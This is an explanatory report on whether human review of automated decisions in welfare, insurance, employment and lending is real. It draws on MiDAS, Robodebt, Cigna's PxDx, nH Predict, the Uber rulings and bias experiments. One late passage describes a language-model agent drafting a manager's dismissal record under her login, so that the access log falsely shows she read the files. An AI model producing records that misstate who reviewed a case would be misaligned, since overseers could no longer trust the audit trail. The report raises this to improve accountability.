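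These changes concern which humans may decide, and neither document lets software refuse food assistance. But a contractor's employee would lack the protection from political and commercial pressure that the 1939 rule was meant to provide, and a company paid per case might give her little time for each one.

State Medicaid staff will soon be under more pressure. *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a rule from CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, requires states to start enforcing a new work condition for some recipients by 1 January 2027. States will also have to check some people's eligibility every six months, and CMS has told them to expect more administrative work and more requests for hearings. States can approve many of these people using payroll data, but a person will have to review the documents of those whom payroll data don't cover,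 such as someone paid in cash or caring for a relative.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan shows what can happen when nobody reviews an automated system's decisions. In October 2013 the state began using MiDAS, a system that searched unemployment claims for fraud. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and could spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job would seem to have earned $500 every week, including those when she truthfully reported having no work.

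MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software could find that she had committed fraud. She then had to repay the money with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and the state could take the debt from her wages and tax refunds. A supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest.

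The system accused nearly 40,000 people, and Ho and colleagues put its error rate at 93%, a figure from an early review of some of the cases. A fuller review by the state in 2017 found that about 85% of some 40,000 fraud findings made by software alone were wrong. It also found errors in about 44% of the roughly 22,600 findings in which a person had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations that people had a part in making.

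The merit rule had applied to Michigan for more than 70 years, but the U.S. Department of Labor did not explain what it meant for fraud software until 1 October 2015, a few weeks after the state had stopped making automatic findings. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), which describes itself as a reminder of existing law, says that agency staff must determine fraud because someone has to judge whether the claimant is believable and what she intended. The department's website still lists the letter as active.

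Michigan might have cited the 2012 handbook in its defence, but an unanswered questionnaire hardly leads to only one conclusion, because the claimant may have lied or never seen it.

An official's signature alone would probably not have protected most of these people, because an official who saw only the averaged wages and the missing reply might well have found fraud too. The other duties in the 2015 letter would have helped more. Before deciding, the state must check a computer match independently, tell the claimant about any conflict in the evidence and give her a chance to answer it. For example, an official who phoned the employer would have learned when the job ended.

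In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2016 its welfare agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

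Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight on average. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the system would count A$500 of unreported income for each of those fortnights and calculate that she owed money. She might have to find payslips from years earlier to disprove this.

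Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated system could start that many in a week.

The averaging was unlawful because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The government conceded this in a test case in November 2019. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million for about 470,000 debts, and in 2021 a court approved a wider settlement. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that officials had been advised before it began that it might be illegal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

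No rule required a human to make the decisions. Australian social security law allowed the head of the department to have computer programs make them, and treated the programs' decisions as the department head's own.

Requiring an official to make the final decision would not have prevented the unlawful debts if officials had simply applied the averaging rule to each file. The government had chosen the method, and a junior official could not have changed it. But requiring an official to find evidence of income in each fortnight would have stopped the averaging, because the files contained no such evidence. It would also have slowed the scheme down. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, raising 470,000 debts would have taken more than 23 years, and the courts would have had time to rule on the first few.

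In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in American public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) want humans involved in individual decisions. But they consider it more effective to ask first whether an algorithm is suitable at all, and not to use it if it isn't, a lesson that fits both scandals. They also warn that agencies usually buy these systems to process huge numbers of cases, so the people who check them need enough time and money to do it.

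### Canada's points system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into use. The score determines whether a human has to make the final decision. The directive is an internal policy and does not bind provinces or private companies.

The directive sorts systems into four levels of impact, from I (little or none) to IV (very high). At levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision.

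According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, even when the officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a final human decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, stops applying once a person has real influence on the outcome.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

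| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 |
| Data | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the level: up to 25% is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

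Suppose a system for reviewing disability benefits scores 90 risk points, or 53%. It is at level III, so a human must make each final decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45%. The system drops to level II and may stop someone's benefit by itself, even though losing it would hurt that person just as much.

The weights can have a similar effect. A system that gets every available point for its impact and for the type of decision has only 60 points, or 36%, and needs about 25 more from the other areas to reach level III. A simple program that uses little data could therefore do great harm and stay at level II. Robodebt was also simple, since it mostly did one division, though its use of personal tax records would have added points for data.

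Under the tool's instructions, departments that do not know the answer to a question should also choose the lowest-scoring option. On questions about risk, this makes the system look safer, whereas a cautious designer would have had them choose the highest-scoring option.

Departments must publish their results and update them when a system changes, so outsiders can at least see and dispute the answers. Scoring also improves on a single rule for everything by letting software handle minor decisions and saving officials' time for serious ones. But the score measures the project as a whole, while a claimant's need for a human decision depends mostly on what she stands to lose. A department could correct for this by treating any system that can end someone's main source of income as level III, whatever its score.

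### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

American health insurers have long had doctors on staff to decide whether care is medically necessary. Many states require a doctor to make that decision before an insurer may refuse to pay on medical grounds, and insurance policies often promise it. In the case that made these rules famous, Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had a doctor sign every denial.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 on a Cigna system called PxDx. It compared the test or treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it justified, and passed claims that didn't match to a company doctor for denial. The doctors could sign denials in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and one doctor denied about 60,000 in a month.

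All 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software that did not use AI and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that PxDx dealt only with bills for care that patients had already received. Nobody therefore went without a test because of PxDx, but patients could still receive bills for hundreds of dollars that their insurance should perhaps have paid. Cigna expected only about 5% of these patients to appeal.

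This is the clearest failure of the three, because the rules already required a human to make the decision. Cigna's doctors were qualified, and they counted as gates under Baum and Laux's test because no denial went out until one of them signed it. They had the authority to disagree, but the process gave them no reason to open the file and almost no time to do so.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that a denial through PxDx met that condition, but the judge disagreed and read the promise of a human decision as requiring more than a signature. The ruling came before any trial of the facts.

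### Four state laws on who may refuse care

Several states have since tightened their rules on denials. Their laws differ in how they describe the doctor's task and how far they restrict the software.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI in the review, but the tool must not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients.

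Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial made on medical grounds. The director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The law applies whether or not the insurer uses AI, which avoids an argument about whether something like PxDx counts as AI.

Texas's SB 815 of 2025 restricts the software more than the other laws do. It bars companies that review care for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", though they may use one for administrative support or to detect fraud. Systems that only suggest or recommend a conclusion also count as automated systems, so using one that recommends a denial may break the law. In California, a reviewer could read such a recommendation before making her own decision.

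Washington's SB 5395 covers prior authorisation, where a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. It allows only licensed physicians and other licensed health professionals to issue denials on medical grounds, and it bars insurers from using AI alone to refuse, delay or change care.

A doctor who signed cases in batches, at 1.2 seconds per case, would clearly break Arizona's law, and would break California's if she never saw the patient's history. But none of the four laws sets a minimum review time. A doctor who opened each file for 20 seconds could say she had reviewed it individually, and a regulator would have to show that she could not have used her own judgement in that time.

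The laws also leave out many patients. Most Americans with health insurance through a large employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating those plans. Federal law also keeps states from regulating most of what private Medicare plans do.

All four laws let software approve care. When software approves a scan, the patient gets what her doctor asked for, and a second doctor's review would only delay it, but a denial may leave her without the scan. Approvals are also far more common than denials, so insurers can keep most of the speed of automation while their doctors review possible denials. The rules for SNAP and Medicaid follow a similar pattern. Software may process a SNAP household's periodic report if nothing has changed, but other reports go to a merit worker. A state may renew Medicaid cover without contacting the person, but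 must give her notice and the right to a hearing before ending it.

The pattern works less well for benefits than for health care. If software wrongly approves a benefit, the state may later demand the money back, as Michigan and Australia did with overpayments they thought they had found. An approval can also be a partial refusal, as when a doctor asks for 20 days in a nursing home and the insurer approves ten, so it matters that California's law covers decisions to change care as well as to deny it.

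### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The other large lawsuit is about nursing home stays. UnitedHealth, the biggest American health insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. The tool compared each patient with about six million others in a database. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted.

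For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours, so a case manager with that target could hardly depart from the prediction, even though UnitedHealth said that the tool was only a guide and that its doctors decided on coverage according to Medicare's rules.

The families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They said that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials, and that more than 90% of the appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than 90%. Even so, a company that loses nine in ten appeals has good reason to check the denials that nobody contested.

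Medicare rules already required a physician or another suitable health professional to review any denial on medical grounds, and since 2024 the reviewer has needed expertise in the kind of care involved. The government has also told insurers that they may not end someone's care on an algorithm's prediction alone and must look at the patient's own condition. If the families are right, the required review did not protect them because the prediction had in practice fixed the date care would end.

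In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families continue with two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The court can decide those by comparing what the company did with its own policy documents, which told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Like Cigna's patients, the families are therefore relying on a requirement for human decisions that their insurer wrote itself.

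## How can an organisation show that a person understood the basis of a decision?

Cigna had signatures showing that a doctor had approved each of its 300,000 denials, but they did not show that anyone had read the files.

A record can prove that a decision-maker approved a decision, examined the evidence or understood why the outcome followed. If a loan officer refuses an €8,000 loan application, her name and a timestamp prove only that she approved the refusal. If the bank's access log shows that she had the applicant's payslips and credit bureau file open for twelve minutes, she probably examined them too. She may still have refused because the score was low and she understood little of the rest. To show that she understood the refusal, the bank needs evidence that she could explain which facts counted against the applicant, how much the score mattered and what would have led her to approve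 the loan.

Some lawyers doubt that an organisation can prove even that a human made a decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) says this is almost impossible to prove to an outsider. The paper adds that an organisation could meet the AI Act's standards for human oversight and still have made a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A signature cannot prove that a human made the decision, but courts have found other evidence to consider.

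### Uber's risk team

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments in cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that people had made these decisions. Software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, and two members of its risk team then decided whether the driver had committed fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that internal protocols told these employees to analyse facts beyond the software's information. The two also had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

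Baum and Laux observe that the test in Article 22's wording is whether a human was part of the process, and Uber said two were. A lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court wanted to know what the employees had contributed, and Uber could not show this for three of the four drivers. Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that Uber also gave no examples or figures for other drivers whom the team had spoken to before deciding.

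Uber's own documents weakened its case. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that Uber's privacy statement described deactivating users identified as fraudsters as an automated decision, and that its messages to drivers were too general to mention anything they had done. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the work of its risk team in Kraków to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

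The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and its message described the behaviour that led to the closure. The court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

An interview is good evidence that an employee examined the case, because it gives her information that the software did not have. It does not prove that she understood the basis of the decision, since she can hold the interview and then do what the software recommends. A protocol shows what staff are supposed to check, but not what two employees in Kraków knew about a particular driver or whether either of them could have recognised a false alarm. Requiring two people to agree is not evidence of understanding if neither of them opens the file.

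The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not done so for two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information. A company that never recorded its reasons would have struggled to comply even if it wanted to.

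Uber now faces a similar argument over a much larger sum. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it almost €825 million for suspending drivers suspected of fraud, and suspending or permanently removing drivers with low ratings, without any human intervention (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). Uber says it never automated permanent removals and will appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If people made those 126 decisions, a file for each driver showing who decided, when and on what evidence would do much to prove it.

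### Who has to prove it

The GDPR has no specific rule on who must prove that a person was involved in a decision. Under Article 5(2), an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles, and under Article 24, that it processes data in line with the regulation as a whole. Under ordinary Dutch procedure, by contrast, whoever relies on a fact generally has to prove it. Lecture slides from Leiden on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the GDPR partly reverses that burden.

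In a December 2023 case about hackers who had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation sued for damages must prove that its security measures were appropriate. The same reasoning ought to apply to human involvement, because the organisation knows what its staff did and the affected person does not. But the Munich court mentioned earlier made a claimant prove that automated scoring had affected her in the way Article 22 requires.

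The Uber judgment suggests a reasonable way to divide the burden of proof. The drivers could show that software had flagged them and that they had lost their accounts. Uber then had to explain what its employees had done, and it lost where it could not. California's SB 947 similarly shifts the burden to the employer, but does so expressly.

### The Morgan cases

The US Supreme Court dealt with the same problem in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture could set the maximum fees that agents charged for selling livestock at stockyards, but only after a full hearing. Agents in Kansas City complained that he had cut their fees without hearing or reading the evidence. The Court held that, if they were right, the order was invalid, because "the one who decides must hear". An examiner could take the evidence and assistants could sift and analyse it, but the official who decided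 had to consider it himself.

The agents then had to find out whether he had. They learned that the Secretary, Henry Wallace, had read parts of the long record to get a general sense of it, read the agents' briefs at home and talked to his staff. The Court struck down his order in 1938 because the agents had not had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's case, not because of how he had reviewed it.

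By the time the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the agents' lawyers had questioned Wallace at length about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. The Court said in *United States v. Morgan* that he should never have had to answer. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a decision, and the Court thought senior officials deserved the same respect.

Under the two decisions, an official must consider the evidence, but the person affected usually cannot ask her whether she did. That person is left with the written record of the evidence the official had, the reasons she gave at the time and the steps she took. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, a 1971 case about a motorway through a park in Memphis, the Supreme Court refused to rely on statements that officials had written for the lawsuit. It added that a judge may question officials if they left no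 findings that explain the decision, or if there is a strong showing of bad faith. An agency that records proper reasons at the time therefore also protects its staff from having to testify.

Documents can sometimes disprove a stated reason without anyone questioning the decision-maker. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record showed that the Commerce Secretary had decided to add it before looking for a justification.

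Software narrows the gap because it keeps records that Wallace's office did not, such as the time of each approval. If an official approves 500 benefit refusals in an hour, the timestamps show that she cannot have considered them, and a court can see this without probing her mind. An official who spends ten minutes on each file is harder to challenge, even if she understands none of them.

The 1941 rule protects government officials, not private managers. In an American discrimination case, lawyers can question a manager under oath about why she dismissed someone, and inconsistent answers can help show that her stated reason was false.

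### What the organisation must explain and keep

The EU's most detailed ruling on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and she asked how the assessment had been done. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

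The Amsterdam court had ruled similarly in 2023, requiring Uber and Ola to disclose which factors they considered and how they weighted them overall, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, adds that the court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold all the information. In the earlier Ola case, the lower court had explained that the information was meant to let drivers check whether the company had used their data correctly and lawfully (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

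These rulings are about explaining the software and do not require a person to have understood it. However, a loan officer who uses a purchased score needs much the same explanation before she decides as the applicant needs afterwards.

The Amsterdam court held that this right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. Once Uber had made it plausible that a person was really involved in the fourth driver's case, it no longer had to explain the software's logic to that driver. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human makes, and notes that Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020.

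Article 86 of the AI Act largely fills this gap. If an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk system for a decision that seriously and adversely affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human made the decision, but it covers only high-risk systems, so people may not be able to use it until the rules for those systems start in December 2027.

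The Act's logging rules provide limited evidence that a person understood the basis of a decision. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, mainly so that companies can spot risks and monitor how the system works. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the log must include who verified each result. The Act has no such requirement for systems that rank applicants or score borrowers, so a bank's log could comply with Article 12 without naming the officer who refused a loan.

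An organisation may also delete the log too soon. The Act's minimum of six months can pass before someone learns that a refusal was based on a mistake. Colorado's new law sets a minimum of three years, which gives people more time to complain and a regulator more time to investigate.

An old log is of limited use if nobody can reconstruct what the system did. Many recruitment tools now use a general-purpose model from another company. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn that the tool's developer may therefore lack the technical information it needs to prove compliance, and that this may make the tool hard for employers to oversee. If the other company updates its model, the same CV may get a different score the next day, so the employer should save the output itself and not expect to reproduce it later.

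SB 947 requires the employer to give the employee a separate, plain-language notice when she learns of the decision, in the language the employer normally uses with her. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026), the notice must disclose the system's role and the human check, name a contact, and set out the employee's rights to a description of her own data and to protection from retaliation. The employer could print most of this on a standard form. The notice discloses that someone checked the output, but not what that person found.

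Under Italy's new decree, workers can request an explanation of a decision. This comes closest to testing understanding, because a designated contact at the company must explain both the reasons for the decision and the AI system's part in it. In Avvenire, the lawyer Ettore Di Stefano advises employers to write down who decides and how that person documents their judgement. He also suggests changing contracts with software suppliers so that the company gets the information in time. He is unsure whether job applicants can also request an explanation.

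The contact need not be the person who made the decision. An articulate personnel officer could read the file beforehand and explain a dismissal better than the manager who signed it. That may help the worker, but it doesn't prove that the manager understood the basis for the dismissal when signing it.

### A record for one dismissal

None of these rules sets out exactly what a decision-maker must write down before the decision takes effect. The table gives an invented example of what a manager might record if an attendance system recommended that she dismiss a warehouse worker.

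| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output as the manager saw it | "19 absences in 12 weeks. Risk score 87 out of 100. Dismissal recommended." Screenshot saved on 8 September. |
| System version | Attendance model 4.2, in use since 3 August |
| Evidence consulted | Timecards, leave file, written warnings of 10 July and 17 August, supervisor's notes, meeting with the worker on 14 September |
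| Reasons in her own words | "He missed 13 shifts without permission. He said his bus had been cut, so we moved him to a later shift on 1 August. He missed seven more after that and couldn't tell me why. If it had been one or two, I would have given him a final warning." |
| Disagreement with the system | "Six of the 19 days were approved leave to care for his father. The system can't see the leave file. I left those days out and ignored the score, because it counts them." |
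| Time spent | 95 minutes on three days, including a 35-minute meeting |

The first two rows record what the system told her. The entries for evidence and time show that she examined the case, especially if they match the access log for the leave file. Her reasons and her disagreement are the best evidence of understanding, because she could not have copied them from the output. She found a mistake, worked out how it affected the score and said what would have changed her mind. A manager who finds nothing wrong should be able to write "none" in the fifth row, because managers will invent disagreements if the form requires one.

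Suppose instead that she approved the recommendation on 8 September without reading anything, and completed the record in October after a letter from the worker's lawyer. The employer can prevent this by blocking the dismissal letter until she has finished the record, and by storing later additions separately with their dates. It should also give the worker her reasons with the dismissal letter, so that he has a copy nobody at the company can change.

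These precautions would not detect a manager who decided based on the score and then searched the file for reasons before sending the letter, because her record would still be complete and on time. The employer could make this harder by having her write down a provisional view before she sees the score, though she may soon learn to guess what the system will recommend.

A language model with access to the files could fill in the whole table in seconds, including the six days of leave and a convincing line about the bus, so good writing would not show that the manager understood the decision. If the model worked as an agent under her login, the access log would record that she had opened the leave file even if she had not. An employer should give software its own login and keep any draft that a model wrote, along with the manager's changes to it. A manager who writes poorly or in a second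 language may reasonably want help with the wording, but she should write her own notes first.

The most direct test is for someone without a stake in the decision to ask the manager a few questions that the record doesn't answer. They could ask why the absences after 1 August mattered more than the earlier ones, or whether she would have dismissed the employee if the system had recommended a warning. A manager who thought about the case should be able to answer easily, while one who signed a model's draft would have to work out the answers while being questioned.

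Asking staff to explain a decision long after they made it can be unfair. A conscientious loan officer who decides 3,000 applications a year will not remember a particular one eight months later, and may sound as if she never understood it. The organisation could instead question staff about a small random sample of decisions, within a few days of each decision, and keep the answers. It would then have evidence of how staff work, collected before anyone complained and before staff knew which decisions would be disputed.

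### Evidence from many decisions

A single file can look careful even when the person who wrote it is usually careless. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that anyone who claims to have a human in a decision process should have to show what effect that person has. An organisation can measure this effect for staff who decide many cases.

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it means little unless the organisation also knows how often the system is wrong. Suppose independent auditors find errors in 4% of a random sample of a bank's AI recommendations. An officer who handled 2,000 similar recommendations would have seen about 80 wrong ones, so if she overrode only two, she accepted nearly all of the wrong ones.

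A high override rate can also mislead, because an officer who knows that her employer counts overrides can produce 80 by reversing cases at random. The bank should check whether her overrides are based on evidence that the system lacked or misread, and whether they were correct.

Planted errors give a clearer answer. Over a year, the bank might add 20 made-up applications to each officer's queue, each with a mistake that anyone who read the documents would notice, such as a payslip showing twice the income that the system used. An officer who finds 17 of them evidently reads the documents. If she finds none, she almost certainly doesn't, because even an officer who properly read only one file in four, chosen at random, and caught every error in those files would have about a 0.3% chance of missing all 20.

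Some of the planted errors should be in recommendations that the system presents as certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that if software asks for closer human attention only when a prediction is doubtful, staff may rubber-stamp the confident ones. It recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether the software prompted the person to intervene, and whether and why they agreed. A bank could use these logs to compare how officers treat errors in confident predictions with how they treat errors in doubtful ones.

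The bank would have to ensure that no planted case leads to a real letter or loan. Staff should know that the bank uses planted cases, but not which cases are planted. The bank should also not turn its records of time spent into speed targets, because that would undermine the care the records are meant to show.

Good results across a caseload do not prove that the person understood the basis of a particular decision. A bank officer who catches 19 out of 20 planted errors has shown that she usually examines the evidence, but she may have skimmed the file of the applicant who is now in court. Her results make the bank's account of that decision more believable, but the bank still needs the file to support it. A manager who dismisses two people a year makes too few decisions to measure this way. Her employer could have her practise on old cases with planted errors, but to defend a real dismissal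 it would depend almost entirely on what she wrote at the time and how well she can answer questions about it.

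## Do human decision-makers correct the system's errors?

A decision-maker may read the file, understand the case and still make the wrong decision. In experiments on hiring and lending, people caught some of a system's errors, but they also followed bad recommendations and rejected good ones.

Researchers distinguish automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output and look less hard for evidence against it, from algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust the output even when it is better than one's own judgement. A bank may have both problems at once.

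### How many wrong reversals are too many?

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Decision-makers correct 30% of these errors, which leaves 350. If they also wrongly reverse 5% of the 9,500 correct outcomes, they add 475 errors, and the total rises from 500 to 825. If they wrongly reverse only 1%, they add 95, and the total falls to 445.

Reviewers break even when they add as many errors as they correct. In this example, that means wrongly reversing 150 of the 9,500 correct outcomes, or about 1.6%. More generally, if the system gets a share *e* of cases wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, they reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly reverse less than *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*) of the correct outcomes. The table uses a catch rate of 30% throughout.

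| System's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors people correct | Break-even rate of wrong reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 7.5% |
| 500 | 150 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.03% |

The more accurate the system, the more careful people have to be about overriding it. If a system makes 100 errors, a loan officer who wrongly reverses one in 200 of its correct decisions already does more harm than good.

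This arithmetic counts every error equally. A wrong refusal may leave a family without food assistance, while a wrong approval costs the state money it may get back. A state could reasonably accept more errors overall in return for fewer wrong refusals.

Checking whether people correct a system's errors requires knowing the right answer. Researchers can design tasks with known answers, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Unfair recommendations are even harder to identify. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* asks whether the people who oversee a hiring tool must adopt its developer's idea of fairness. If they don't have to, two overseers could disagree about whether the same recommendation is an error. The paper concludes that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias affected a decision.

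### A European experiment on hiring and lending

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had paid back more.

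The professionals saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. One group of 460 decided without AI. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The remaining 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used both gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

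The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women on average. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, and those who used the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not remove bias based on nationality.

The generic model had this effect even though people often ignored it. When a model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But a weak influence that always pushes in the same direction can still change who gets the job, so a bank's officers could override its system frequently without removing its bias.

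In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well.

The experiment gave the professionals little chance to do better than the models. They saw the same six facts that the generic model used, and could not read a CV or phone a previous employer.

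### People who copied a biased system

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would resist racial bias in an AI system's advice. They recruited 528 people in the United States through an online research platform, so most were probably not professional recruiters. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was not qualified for the job. The researchers made up the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were.

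The table shows how often participants chose more white than non-white candidates for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

| AI advice | Share of choices with a white majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Recommended both groups equally | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% |
| Recommended only non-white candidates | 9% |

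The researchers based the moderate bias on the preferences of real language models. At that level, participants followed the AI almost exactly. It favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and they did so 75% of the time. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions.

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, says people were "perfectly willing to accept" the bias unless it was obvious. She also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review, an arrangement the experiment imitated.

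But participants had to choose three people when four were about equally good, so they could easily use the recommendation to break the tie. The results do not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate on an AI system's recommendation. As with overrides at a bank, the bias may be visible only across many decisions.

Some participants also paid little attention. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 screenings because someone had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended.

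### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 applications for a software job that needed strong mathematics. He built the applications from the records of real people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew which were good enough. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with a system roughly how accurate it was.

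Every recruiter practised on 12 applications and received feedback. The results below cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for recruiters with AI are approximate because each is the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effect.

| AI system | Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
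|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI can make people "fall asleep at the wheel" and that a firm may get better decisions by giving its staff a weaker system. The evidence for this is mixed. The one-percentage-point gap between the weaker and better systems could easily be chance. When he also counted how confident recruiters were, the gap was larger but only borderline significant. The evidence is much clearer that recruiters with the weaker system spent more time on each application, about 50% longer.

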